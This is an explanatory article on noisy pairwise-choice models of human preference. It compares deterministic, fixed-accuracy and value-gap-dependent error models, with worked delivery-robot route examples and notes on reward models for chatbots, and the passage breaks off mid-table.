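# Noisy pairwise-choice models of human preference: certain answers, fixed error rates, and error rates that depend on how similar the options are

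## A choice between two options and the weights behind it

A noisy pairwise-choice model describes how a person chooses between two options, and how often that choice goes against their own preferences. The statisticians Bradley and Terry published one of the best-known such models in 1952. Engineers now use these models in computer programs that infer what a person cares about from their choices. The program, called the learner, shows the person many pairs of options and records which one they choose from each. In robotics, the options are usually two ways of doing a task, such as two routes through a building. In chatbot training, they are two replies to the same prompt.

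Researchers turned to comparisons largely because demonstrations and scores work badly. Steering a robot arm with many joints is hard, so people's demonstrations often fall short of what they want. Even a competent demonstration can mislead. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. People also cannot reliably attach a number to a robot's action, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) note in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Picking the better of two is easier. In an early robotics example, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, presented a program that learned from comparisons how people wanted a simulated car to drive. Lambert makes a similar case for language models in *On “Preferences” and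 Preference Data*, arguing that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

The drawback of a pairwise choice is that it gives very little information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) puts it at one bit per comparison, since the answer only tells the learner which of the two options was chosen. A learner with only a few dozen answers has to decide how far to trust each one.

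### Utility as a weighted sum

Describe each option by a list of numbers, its features. The usual assumption is that the person values an option with features $x$ at

$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where the weight vector $w$ holds one number per feature, saying how much the person cares about it. The learner knows the features and wants the weights.

The feature difference $d$ is the features of the first option minus those of the second. The value gap is the difference in utility, $w \cdot d$, found by multiplying each weight by the matching entry of $d$ and adding up the results. If the gap is positive, the first option is better and choosing it is the correct answer; if it is negative, the second is. Anything the two options have in common cancels out. Some papers, such as *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020), score options by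 cost instead, so the lower number is better and the signs flip, but the model is otherwise the same.

Real preferences may not add up this neatly. The Gaussian-process paper calls the linear assumption "very limiting" because a weighted sum of hand-written features cannot express enough. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend it with an older argument of Ng and Russell's: linear scores keep the computation manageable, and any curvature can go into the features. For example, if a person stops caring about extra room once a robot is two metres away, a feature that levels off at two metres keeps the sum linear. This defense seems right, but it leaves a lot of work to whoever writes the feature list. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, reduce that work by having a neural network learn additional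 features from the same comparisons.

### Two routes for a robot

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes, and the only features that matter are the time a route saves and the distance it keeps from people, both in scaled units. The person's true weight vector is $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, so a unit of distance from people is worth somewhat more than a unit of time. The learner might show the four pairs of routes below. Feature distance is the straight-line length of $d$, which measures how much the two routes' features differ, regardless of the routes' values.

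| Pair | Feature difference (time saved, distance from people) | Value gap | Feature distance | Better route | What a correct answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.41 | first | $w_1 + w_2 > 0$ |
| B | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.08 | 0.45 | first | $w_2 < 2w_1$ |
| C | (2, −1.4) | 0.08 | 2.44 | first | $w_2 < 1.43w_1$ |
| D | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 1.41 | second | $w_2 > w_1$ |

Pair A is easy because the first route is faster and stays farther from people. In the other three pairs, the first route is faster but passes closer to people, so the person choosing has to trade time against distance.

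The last column follows from the sign of the value gap. In pair D, choosing the second route correctly means $w_1 - w_2 < 0$, so the person cares more about distance from people than about time. If every possible weight vector is plotted with $w_1$ on one axis and $w_2$ on the other, the points where $w_1 = w_2$ form a straight line through the origin, and the answer places the true weights on one side of it. For any pair, the weight vectors that make the two options exactly equal satisfy $w \cdot d = 0$. These vectors form a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane (the same thing in more dimensions) beyond that. This boundary always passes through the origin because someone whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all options. A correct answer therefore confines $w$ to one side of the boundary, called a half-space. Shi and Knox build their method on this picture,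 and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same constraint for a teacher who makes no mistakes.

The cut depends only on the direction of $d$. A pair with difference (2, −2) divides the sheet exactly as pair D does, although its value gap is twice as large and a real person might well find the question easier.

Multiplying $w$ by a positive number also leaves every correct answer unchanged, because it multiplies every value gap by that number and keeps the gap's sign. The correct routes are therefore the same for a person with weights (6, 8), (0.06, 0.08) or (0.6, 0.8). So correct answers can reveal the direction of $w$ but not its length. Shi and Knox therefore fix the length at 1, which leaves one fewer unknown than there are features. With two features, the only unknown is an angle, which for the true weights is about 53 degrees from the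 time axis.

If the person answers all four pairs correctly, the half-planes overlap in a wedge between 45 and about 55 degrees. Pairs C and D alone produce that wedge. Pair A has by far the largest value gap of the four, but it does not narrow the wedge further.

Other kinds of feedback can also be treated as comparisons between options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a person's correction of a robot as a comparison between the corrected path and the original, and a perfectly rational demonstration as a preference for the demonstrated path over every alternative.

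### Two meanings of "similar"

Nearly everyone in this literature assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are similar. "Similar" has two meanings, which pairs B and C distinguish.

The two routes in pair B are almost the same, except that one saves a little time and passes slightly closer to people. In pair C, the first route saves a great deal of time but passes much closer to people, and these two large differences almost cancel. The value gap is 0.08 in both pairs, but the feature distance is 0.45 for B and 2.44 for C. A person might hesitate over B because the routes barely differ, and over C because the large differences favor opposite routes. Whether the person errs equally often on both pairs is an empirical question that the definitions don't answer.

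With a weight vector of length 1, the value gap is never larger than the feature distance, so options that are close in features are also close in value. Options that are close in value can still be far apart in features, as in Pair C.

A learner can compute the feature distance of any pair before asking about it, but the value gap depends on the weights the learner is trying to find. However, feature distance depends partly on the choice of units. Halving the unit of time changes pair C to (4, −1.4) and its feature distance to 4.24, while the weight on time halves to compensate and the value gap stays at 0.08. Anyone who claims that errors depend on feature distance therefore needs to explain which units the person uses when judging how similar the options are.

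Authors do not always say which sense of "similar" they mean. Wilde and colleagues write that users may be unsure when two paths are "relatively similar". Their method makes clear that they mean similar in value, since they expect users to easily tell apart paths that differ in the user's cost. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two senses. They simulate one kind of error that depends on the distance between two robot motions and another that depends on the gap in their total reward.

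### Why an answer may disagree with the model

Suppose the learner had the true weights for time and distance and still saw the person choose the route that scores worse under them. At least four things could explain that choice.

The person may have ignored a feature that the learner counts. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee while paying little attention to how close the arm comes to a human. They model this by giving each feature its own multiplier in each question, and a multiplier of zero removes the feature from the choice. In the route example, a person who overlooks distance from people judges by time alone. That person still answers A, B and C correctly but gets D wrong. The answer to C is correct only by luck, because ignoring distance turns a near-tie into a difference of 1.2 in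 favour of the first route. A learner can also cause this on purpose. Merker and colleagues have the robot tell people which features to concentrate on, and then interpret the answer as if the other features had played no part.

The person may also count a feature that the learner lacks, which Wilde and colleagues mention as a possible reason users depart from their model. Suppose the first route in pair C crosses a freshly mopped floor, and avoiding that is worth 0.1 to the person. The real balance is then 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02, so the person picks the second route. That choice is right given what the person values, but the learner has only two features and records an error. The wet floor would not change the choice in pair A, where the gap is 1.4.

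A third possibility is that the person cannot tell two close options apart. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the simulated person reads each option's value with a small random error, and so often picks the worse option when the values are close but almost never when they are far apart. Misjudging the value gap by 0.1 is enough to reverse B or C, but not A or D. Li and colleagues add cases in which two motions look alike or the viewer misses a decisive visual detail, such as a barely visible football. The football example could also count as an ignored feature, so the boundaries between these sources of error are not sharp.

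Finally, the person may press the wrong button or lose concentration for a moment. This kind of error, called a lapse, has nothing to do with the options, so it is as likely on pair A as on pair B. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates accidental mistakes by flipping a person's label with a fixed probability, a method from an earlier benchmark called B-Pref.

Asking about the same pair again partly separates these sources. Lapses and misjudgements of near-ties vary from one time to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, and some of their choices changed. A missing feature tends to produce the same "error" in the learner's data both times, because a person who minds wet floors today will probably still mind them on Thursday. An ignored feature also produces a repeated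 error for as long as the person keeps overlooking it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among annotators who rate chatbot replies. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one intended.

This sorting is rough. An ignored feature can look like random noise if the person's attention wanders between sessions, and someone who cannot tell two options apart may always choose the one on the left, which looks like a firm preference. The distinction still matters in practice because a learner can reduce the effect of lapses by repeating a question and taking the majority answer, but a thousand repetitions of pair D will not help if the person never looks at how close the robot comes to people. Bıyık also makes the standard assumption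 that, given the weights and the question, each answer is independent of the others, which lets the learner multiply the probabilities of the answers together. This assumption fails when someone overlooks a feature in one question, because they are likely to overlook it in the next.

There may be no stable weight vector to find. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Lambert adds that preferences over complicated things can be circular, with the first option beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. No weighted sum can produce such a cycle. The error models all assume an underlying preference that answers can misreport, which is fairly safe for two robot routes but much less so for two essays on a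 contested moral question.

### What the learner assumes about mistakes

A learner can rarely determine which of these things happened, so it has to make an assumption about errors. It can treat every answer as correct. It can assume that the person answers every pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. Or it can let the probability of an error depend on the difference in value between the two options or on their features.

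The choice of error model matters in robotics because the learner asks few questions and relies heavily on each answer. If the person mistakenly picks the first route in pair D, a learner that treats every answer as correct concludes that $w_1 > w_2$ and discards the half of the sheet that contains the true weights. No later answer can bring them back, and the robot then passes closer to people than its owner would like. A learner that allows for mistakes keeps the true weights as a possibility, but it must still assign a probability to a mistake on each pair, and that probability should perhaps be lower for pair A than for pair B.

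Developers of language models face the same decision with far more data and much vaguer features. Lambert explains that they usually reduce human judgements to a chosen and a rejected reply, then use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model, a program that gives any reply a single score. That score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the annotator's culture and the screen layout. The developers then train the chatbot hard to raise the score. If annotators consistently overlook factual errors because the prose is smooth, a reward model that treats their mistakes as random will learn that people value smooth prose.

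## Treating answers as certain, or as right with a fixed probability

The simplest assumption is that the person never answers wrongly. Under this assumption, called deterministic feedback, the learner keeps only the weight vectors that agree with every answer so far. These vectors form the feasible set.

This set is easy to work with. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that it is always convex, meaning that if two weight vectors are feasible, so is every point on the straight line between them. The learner also doesn't have to guess an error rate. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) counts this as a reason to prefer feasible sets, since the learner then doesn't have to estimate probability distributions or compute difficult Bayesian updates (revisions of its probabilities after each answer).

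The set can also shrink quickly. If the learner starts with a million candidate weight vectors and each question rules out half of those left, twenty correct answers leave about one. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies this halving procedure and shows when there are questions that split the candidates nearly evenly.

Researchers who study decision-making still develop deterministic methods, which they call polyhedral because the flat cuts leave a shape with flat sides. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) proves how quickly one such method converges. It acknowledges that statistical methods can handle wrong answers but says they often take more computation. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) criticizes this line of research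 for paying too little attention to wrong answers.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the learner in the delivery robot example already knows that neither weight is negative, since nobody wants the robot to be slow or to brush past people. The direction of the weight vector is then an angle between 0 and 90 degrees from the time axis. The true angle is about 53 degrees.

The learner shows the person pair B, where the first route is better by 0.08, but the person picks the second. Treated as certain, this answer implies that $0.4w_1 - 0.2w_2 < 0$, so the second weight must be more than twice the first. The learner therefore keeps only the angles above 63 degrees and excludes the true angle.

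Later the learner asks about a new pair, E, with feature difference (1, −0.6). The value gap is 0.12, and the person correctly picks the first route. That answer requires $w_2 < 1.67w_1$, or an angle below about 59 degrees. The feasible set contained only angles above 63 degrees, so it is now empty. The learner can tell that something went wrong but not which answer caused it, because removing either the answer to B or the answer to E makes the rest consistent.

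Many learners that look for informative questions would never have asked about E, because every angle above 63 degrees predicts the second route for that pair and they would treat the answer as known. They would ask about pairs whose boundary runs through the remaining wedge, for example at 75 degrees. A person whose true angle is 53 degrees correctly gives the answer that implies "below 75", and the wedge shrinks to between 63 and 75. Each further correct answer shrinks it toward the lower edge. After a dozen correct answers, the learner has settled almost exactly on 63 degrees, ten degrees from the truth, and no two answers contradict each other.

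Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, tried the deterministic model on 31 people. The participants drew traffic rules (roads, areas to avoid and speed limits) for a robot on the map of a simulated factory. The program then showed each participant up to 20 pairs of routes. One route was the best found so far and the other was an alternative that often broke some of the rules, so the choices revealed how much each rule mattered. At the start, the rules made the robot's trips take 1.81 times as long as they would have with no rules, and by the end 1.55 times as long.

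Wilde and colleagues think the program could learn this much from so few questions because it used the deterministic model, and they expect that a probabilistic model would usually need more. But the result is only modest evidence that the model recovers what people want, because the program began by treating every rule as unbreakable, so accepting an alternative usually shortened the trip, and because nobody knew the participants' true weights.

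For 4 of the 31 participants, the feasible set was empty. These contradictions appeared only when answers from different trips were combined. Within a single trip, the program offered only alternatives that were still feasible, so the set could not become empty, just as in the wedge that shrinks toward 63 degrees. An empty set proves that the answers do not all fit one weighted sum, but a non-empty set proves very little. If people erred at random on 15% of questions, about 30 of the 31 participants would make at least one mistake in 20 answers.

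One repair is to let the learner overrule answers. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) sketches a version that gives each answer a 0-1 variable. At 0 the learner accepts the answer, and at 1 it reverses the inequality. In the robot example, reversing either B or E makes the feasible set non-empty again. The learner therefore needs a rule for choosing which answers to reverse. An obvious rule is to reverse as few as possible, and a simple probability model leads to the same rule.

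### One error rate for every pair

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, replace certainty with an accuracy. If the person's weight vector is $w$ and the feature difference is $d$, then

$$P(\text{first option chosen} \mid w) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } w \cdot d > 0 \\ 1-p & \text{if } w \cdot d < 0 \end{cases}$$

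where $p$ is above one half. Their general model gives every pair its own accuracy, partly so that $p$ can depend on how similar the two routes are. They fix it at a single number only in their simulations. The fixed-accuracy model is therefore a special case of what they propose, although it is the case they test and defend. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde and colleagues write the model with one $p$ for all pairs, and point out that $p = 1$ turns it back into the deterministic model.

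A fixed error rate can also be one part of a broader simulation of human error. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* flips labels at a fixed rate and separately simulates hesitation over close calls and questions that the person skips. Its fixed rate therefore covers only lapses, whereas the rate in the fixed-accuracy model has to cover every reason for a wrong answer.

To see what the learner does with this assumption, take any candidate weight vector and suppose the person has given $n$ answers, $m$ of which disagree with it. If the answers are independent, the probability of seeing exactly those answers from someone with those weights is

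$$p^{\,n-m}(1-p)^{m} = p^{\,n}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{m}$$

The factor $p^n$ is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the learner compares them. Each wrong prediction then divides the candidate's probability by $p/(1-p)$. This divisor is about 2.3 at $p = 0.7$, about 5.7 at $p = 0.85$, and 19 at $p = 0.95$. As $p$ approaches 1, it grows without limit, so a single wrong prediction eliminates the candidate, as in the deterministic model.

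If the learner starts with a flat prior, which treats all candidates as equally likely, the most probable candidate is the one with the fewest disagreements for any $p$ between one half and 1. The value of $p$ affects how confident the learner is in that candidate.

The first of three candidates is the true vector, (0.6, 0.8). The second, (0.8, 0.6), describes someone in more of a hurry, and the third, (0.28, 0.96), describes someone who cares mostly about keeping the robot away from people. The table below shows the learner's probabilities with $p = 0.85$ as it receives the wrong answer to B and then four correct answers.

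| Answer received | Candidates that disagree | True | Hurried | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B: second route (wrong) | true, hurried | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| E: first route | cautious | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C: first route | cautious | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| D: second route | hurried | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A: first route | none | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The wrong answer makes the cautious vector the most probable, and question E makes the three candidates equally probable again. Each then has one disagreement, which is enough for a deterministic learner to eliminate all three and leave the feasible set empty. By the end, the true vector has one disagreement and the others have two each. The true vector is therefore the most probable whether $p$ is 0.7 or 0.95, but its final probability is 0.54 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

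The value of $p$ matters more if the learner averages the candidates instead of choosing the most probable one, as Wilde and colleagues do in their maximum-regret method. A higher assumed $p$ makes each answer, right or wrong, move the average further. After the wrong answer to B, the average of the three vectors points at 66 degrees if the learner assumes $p = 0.85$, but at 61 degrees if it assumes $p = 0.7$.

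The simple count also depends on $p$ being the same for every pair. Suppose the person answers one pair correctly 99% of the time and the others 60% of the time. A disagreement on the first pair divides a candidate's probability by 99, and a disagreement on any other pair divides it by 1.5, so one disagreement on the first pair outweighs eleven on the others. Weighting the disagreements correctly would then require knowing which pairs the person answers more accurately. The fixed-accuracy model avoids that problem by assuming the accuracy doesn't vary.

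### The case for a fixed rate

People hesitate between two nearly identical routes, so a fixed error rate is clearly unrealistic. Its defenders have two main arguments, and the first concerns units.

In a value-gap model, the error rate depends on the size of $w \cdot d$, and a learner often fixes the length of $w$ at 1. Suppose an engineer switches both of the delivery robot's features to units a hundred times smaller, which makes every feature difference a hundred times larger. If the learner keeps the length of $w$ at 1, the gap in pair C becomes 8 instead of 0.08, and the model treats a near-tie as an easy question even though the person and the routes have not changed.

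Wilde and colleagues call this dependence on scale a major drawback of the model that Sadigh and colleagues used for their simulated car. When they used that model for comparison, they had to set its rationality parameter by hand for each scenario to get users who were right about 90% of the time. The fixed-accuracy model needs no adjustment because rescaling the features never changes which option is better.

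This argument is strong against a learner that uses the same rationality parameter across tasks. It is weaker against a learner that estimates the parameter, because the estimate can adjust for the change of units. But estimating the parameter takes answers, and a robot that asks 20 questions has few available for this.

The second argument is that people may choose for reasons the learner does not know about. Wilde and colleagues describe a warehouse operator whose preferences change with the day of the week, or who wants the robot to stay out of some area for a while. The learner has no feature for either, so the operator seems erratic. Some of the operator's "errors" will be on pairs of routes that the learner considers far apart in value. A model in which such errors almost never happen would need a large change in its weights to explain them. The fixed-accuracy model applies the same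 moderate penalty to every unexpected answer, however far apart the routes are.

Picking the candidate with the fewest disagreements can also be justified without assuming the error model. Nowak considers the case where no candidate is correct, for example because the person uses a feature the learner lacks. A sensible goal is then to find the candidate that best predicts the person's answers, and the standard method is to ask randomly drawn questions and pick the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Questions chosen to split the candidates may be a poor sample for this purpose. Nowak therefore chooses a third of the questions to split the candidates, draws a third at random, and uses the rest to compare the two resulting favorites where they disagree. The general guarantee is loose. After $n$ questions, the expected error rate may exceed that of the better favorite by as much as $\sqrt{3/n}$,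 which is still 0.1 when $n$ is 300. A candidate that predicts the person's answers well will also reproduce any consistent mistake in them.

### Learning the route instead of the weights

A robot does not need the exact weights if many weight vectors lead it to choose the same route. Suppose the delivery robot has only three routes, with the scores below for time saved and distance from people.

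| Route | Time saved | Distance from people | Utility under the true weights | Best when the angle is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | below 27° |
| Middle | 1.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 27° to 56° |
| Wide | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | above 56° |

A robot that estimated the angle at 30 degrees would satisfy the person as well as one that had the correct value of 53, because both would take the middle route. Wilde and colleagues call a set of weight vectors that give the same route an equivalence region. Their learner assigns probabilities to these regions instead of to individual vectors, so it scores a list of routes instead of a continuous space of weights. The deterministic program in the factory study used the same idea and stopped asking about a trip once all the feasible weights gave the same route.

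Scoring is more complicated when a boundary cuts through a region. Comparing the fast route with the wide one tests whether the angle is above or below 45 degrees, but the middle route's region includes angles on both sides of 45. Wilde and colleagues treat the answer as uninformative about such a region and assign the answer a likelihood of one half there, compared with $p$ for a region consistent with the answer and $1-p$ for one inconsistent with it.

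This can briefly mislead the learner even when the person answers correctly. With $p = 0.85$ and equal starting probabilities, if the person correctly chooses the wide route over the fast one, the wide route's probability rises to 0.57, while the middle route, which is the best, stays at 0.33. A correct answer comparing the middle and wide routes then raises the middle route to 0.63. The paper reports the same difficulty on a larger scale, with the learner making little progress when most of its boundaries cut through the region that contains the true weights.

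The likelihood of one half also means that the number of disagreements alone no longer determines the ranking. A region that agrees with three answers and disagrees with one has likelihood $p^3(1-p)$, which is 0.092 at $p = 0.85$ but 0.043 at $p = 0.95$. A region that all four boundaries cut has likelihood one sixteenth, or 0.063, whatever $p$ is. The first region therefore ranks higher at $p = 0.85$, and the second ranks higher at $p = 0.95$. The rule that $p$ affects only confidence is exact for single weight vectors but approximate for regions.

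The number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of traffic rules, so the learner in the paper works with a sample of them.

### What repetition can guarantee

Wilde and colleagues prove that their learner eventually finds the right region. The core of the proof is a single pair that the person answers over and over. If the person is right $k$ times out of $n$, and the learner assumes an accuracy of $\hat{p}$, its probability for the correct side of the boundary is

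$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}\right)^{n-2k}}$$

If a person is right more than half the time, their right answers will outnumber their wrong ones by a growing margin in the long run. The exponent therefore becomes more negative, the second term in the denominator approaches 0, and the probability approaches 1. For example, 12 right answers in 20 repetitions give an exponent of −4, and a learner that assumes $\hat{p} = 0.85$ then assigns the correct side a probability of 99.9%. The assumed accuracy need not match the true one, as long as both are above one half.

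The full result extends this to many pairs under three conditions. The person must be more likely right than wrong on every pair. The proof also assumes that the answers are independent. Finally, the questions must keep providing evidence against every wrong region. This means that, for each wrong region, the number of comparisons between the best route and some other route that place the region on the losing side must grow without limit. Wilde and colleagues show that their method of choosing questions satisfies this third condition, but they give no guarantee about how many questions it takes.

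The first condition can fail even when someone is right 85% of the time overall, because they can still be wrong nearly every time on a particular pair. For example, a person who never notices how close the robot comes to people will nearly always get pair D wrong. Repeating the question then makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. After twenty wrong answers on D, a learner with $\hat{p} = 0.85$ favors the wrong option by more than $10^{15}$ to one.

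An ignored feature can also break the guarantee through the third condition. Suppose the person pays attention to distance in 85% of sessions and overlooks it throughout the rest. Across many sessions, the accuracy on pair D is 85%, which matches the rate in the model. But within a single session, the answers to D are either all right or all wrong. If a learner asks about D twenty times in one session, there is a 15% chance that all twenty answers are wrong, however low a probability the learner calculates.

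Nowak also assumes that each repeated answer is an independent draw, so a majority vote over five answers cuts an error rate of 15% to under 3%. But Nowak shows that reweighting the candidates after each answer gives a better guarantee for the same number of questions. This scheme penalizes candidates that disagree with an answer by the same fixed factor as the fixed-accuracy model.

### Guessing the accuracy wrongly

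A learner rarely knows how accurate a person is, so the model would be of little use if it required a precise value. To test whether it does, Wilde and colleagues simulated users who were right either 70% or 85% of the time. The learner assumed either the correct value or one that was 0.1 too high or too low. They ran each combination 20 times on two sets of traffic rules, one with 26 constraints and one with 52, with 20 questions per run.

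Misjudging $p$ by 0.1 made very little difference. The users' real accuracy mattered much more. When users were right 70% of the time, the learner made little progress on the larger set of rules, but at 85% it did about equally well on both sets.

Much of this is because the ranking of individual weight vectors depends only on how many answers each one disagrees with. A learner that assumes answers are right with probability 0.95 instead of 0.85 divides a vector's likelihood by 19 instead of 5.7 for each disagreement, but given the same answers it ranks the vectors in the same order. The argument is somewhat weaker for regions of weight vectors, and when the assumed probability affects which questions the learner asks, but evidently not enough to matter in these simulations.

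Theory suggests that overestimating a person's error rate is safer than underestimating it. Nowak lets the true error rate vary between questions, up to a ceiling below one half, and shows that the expected odds against the true candidate never rise if the assumed error rate is at least that ceiling. Take two candidates at even odds, a question that separates them, and a person who errs 15% of the time. If the learner assumes 25%, the expected odds against the truth fall from 1 to 0.73. If it assumes 5%, they rise to 2.9, because each wrong answer multiplies the odds by 19. Rare bad runs account for that rise, and an average over 20 trials could easily miss them. A learner that is unsure about $p$, the probability of a right answer, should therefore probably choose a low value, which means assuming a higher error rate.

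The test is also narrow, because the simulated users had a single error rate and the learner assumed the right kind of model with a slightly wrong rate. The results do not show what happens when errors cluster on certain pairs. Wilde and colleagues test such a case in the maximum-regret paper. They keep the learner's $p$ at 0.85 while the simulated users err more often on close choices, and they still report strong performance.

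Wilde and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of fixing $p$: the learner may not make full use of accurate answers, because it assumes the same amount of noise in all of them. If the person is right 99% of the time on pairs as easy as A, a disagreement there should divide a candidate's probability by 99. A learner that assumes 85% everywhere divides it by only 5.7, so it needs nearly three such answers to lower the probability as much as one should.

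The three candidates show the same loss. The hurried and cautious vectors both ended with a probability of 0.13 because each had two disagreements. If the hurried vector were the true one, the person would have made two mistakes on pairs with a value gap of 0.20. If the cautious vector were true, one of the two mistakes would have been choosing a route that was worse by 0.78 on pair C. Most people would find the second case much harder to believe, but the fixed-accuracy model gives both the same probability.

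## Errors that become more common as the options get closer in value

We can distinguish those two mistakes by letting the probability of an error fall as the value gap grows. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a mechanism with this effect. In his model, a person perceives each option's utility with a random error and picks whichever option seems better at that moment.

Suppose the two options have utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the person's errors in perceiving them are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The person picks the first option when $u_1 + \varepsilon_1 > u_2 + \varepsilon_2$, which rearranges to

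$$\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < g$$

where $g = w \cdot d$ is the value gap. If the first option is better, it loses only when the errors favor the second by more than the gap.

### Normal errors and Gumbel errors

Thurstone took the errors to be normal. If each has standard deviation $s$, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, so

$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

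where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this the probit curve.

A different distribution gives a simpler formula. Suppose each error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below $\varepsilon$ is $\exp(-e^{-\beta\varepsilon})$. Fix the first error at some value $t$. The first option then wins with probability $\exp(-e^{-\beta(t+g)})$. To average over all values of $t$, substitute $z = e^{-\beta t}$, which has density $e^{-z}$:

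$$P(\text{first}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-z}\,e^{-z e^{-\beta g}}\,dz = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta g}}$$

This is the logistic curve, usually written $\sigma(\beta g)$. Hardly anyone believes that perception errors follow a Gumbel distribution. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) attributes the choice of this curve to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

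Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula, which does not involve perception, gives each item a positive strength $v$. The first item beats the second with probability $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$. Setting $v = e^{\beta u}$ and dividing top and bottom by $v_1$ gives the logistic curve again. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to larger sets, where the chance of picking an option is proportional to its strength.

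The random error can represent something other than flawed perception. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists call the logistic version a binary logit model. They often interpret the error as whatever the person considers but the analyst cannot see. Chatbot developers collect judgements from many people, and Sun and colleagues show that the formula can then hold even if each person would always give the same answer to the same question. Each annotator has a fixed bias about each reply, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question.

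### What beta does

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how fast errors disappear as the gap grows. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) explain in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* that the person answers at random when $\beta = 0$ and never errs when $\beta$ is infinite. The table gives the probability of a correct answer for the four pairs of routes. The last column uses a normal curve that stays within 0.01 of the logistic curve everywhere.

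| Pair | Size of value gap | Fixed accuracy | Logistic, $\beta = 5$ | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.999 | 0.99998 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The logistic and normal curves look identical on a graph, and the choice between them hardly matters for close pairs. It matters much more for pair A, where the logistic curve predicts one error in about 1,100 answers and the normal curve one in about 50,000. A learner that assumes normal errors would therefore assign a much lower probability to a wrong answer on that pair.

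### The case for the value gap

The main argument for these models is that people find it hard to choose between options of nearly equal value. Sun and colleagues call this a reasonable assumption, citing psychological research on how people tell similar things apart. Their own theory assumes only that accuracy rises with the gap in value, somewhere between one half and 1, which is a much weaker assumption than a logistic curve. Experiments are needed to determine whether human choices follow the specific curves.

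If the assumption is right, a person's consistency reveals how strongly they prefer one option. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

$$g = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

so someone who picks the first route in pair B 60% of the time, with $\beta = 5$, must have a value gap of about 0.08. Neither a deterministic learner nor one with a fixed accuracy could get anything but the sign of the gap from those answers. The formula also ties pairs together, because the odds multiply. If a person picks route X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, they should pick X over Z 90% of the time.

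This works only for fairly close pairs. After a hundred independent answers to pair B, the learner could estimate the gap to within about 0.04 either way. After a hundred answers to pair A, there would most likely be no errors, and the learner could infer only that the gap is large. Sun and colleagues find the same problem in their proofs, where the bound on the error in the estimated gap grows without limit as the probability nears 0 or 1. They conclude that developers should compare replies that are fairly close in value.

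When many people supply the answers, a 60–40 split could mean that everyone is close to indifferent, or that two groups have strong, opposite preferences. A single Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish these cases. The economics survey notes that standard Bradley–Terry reward learning can therefore behave like a "hidden social welfare function", which determines whose preferences count without anyone having chosen it.

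For a single person, making the error rate depend on the value gap fixes the problem with the three candidate weight vectors. Suppose the learner sees the same five answers as before, starting with the wrong answer to pair B, and uses the logistic curve with $\beta = 5$.

| Error model | True | Hurried | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed accuracy, $p = 0.85$ | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
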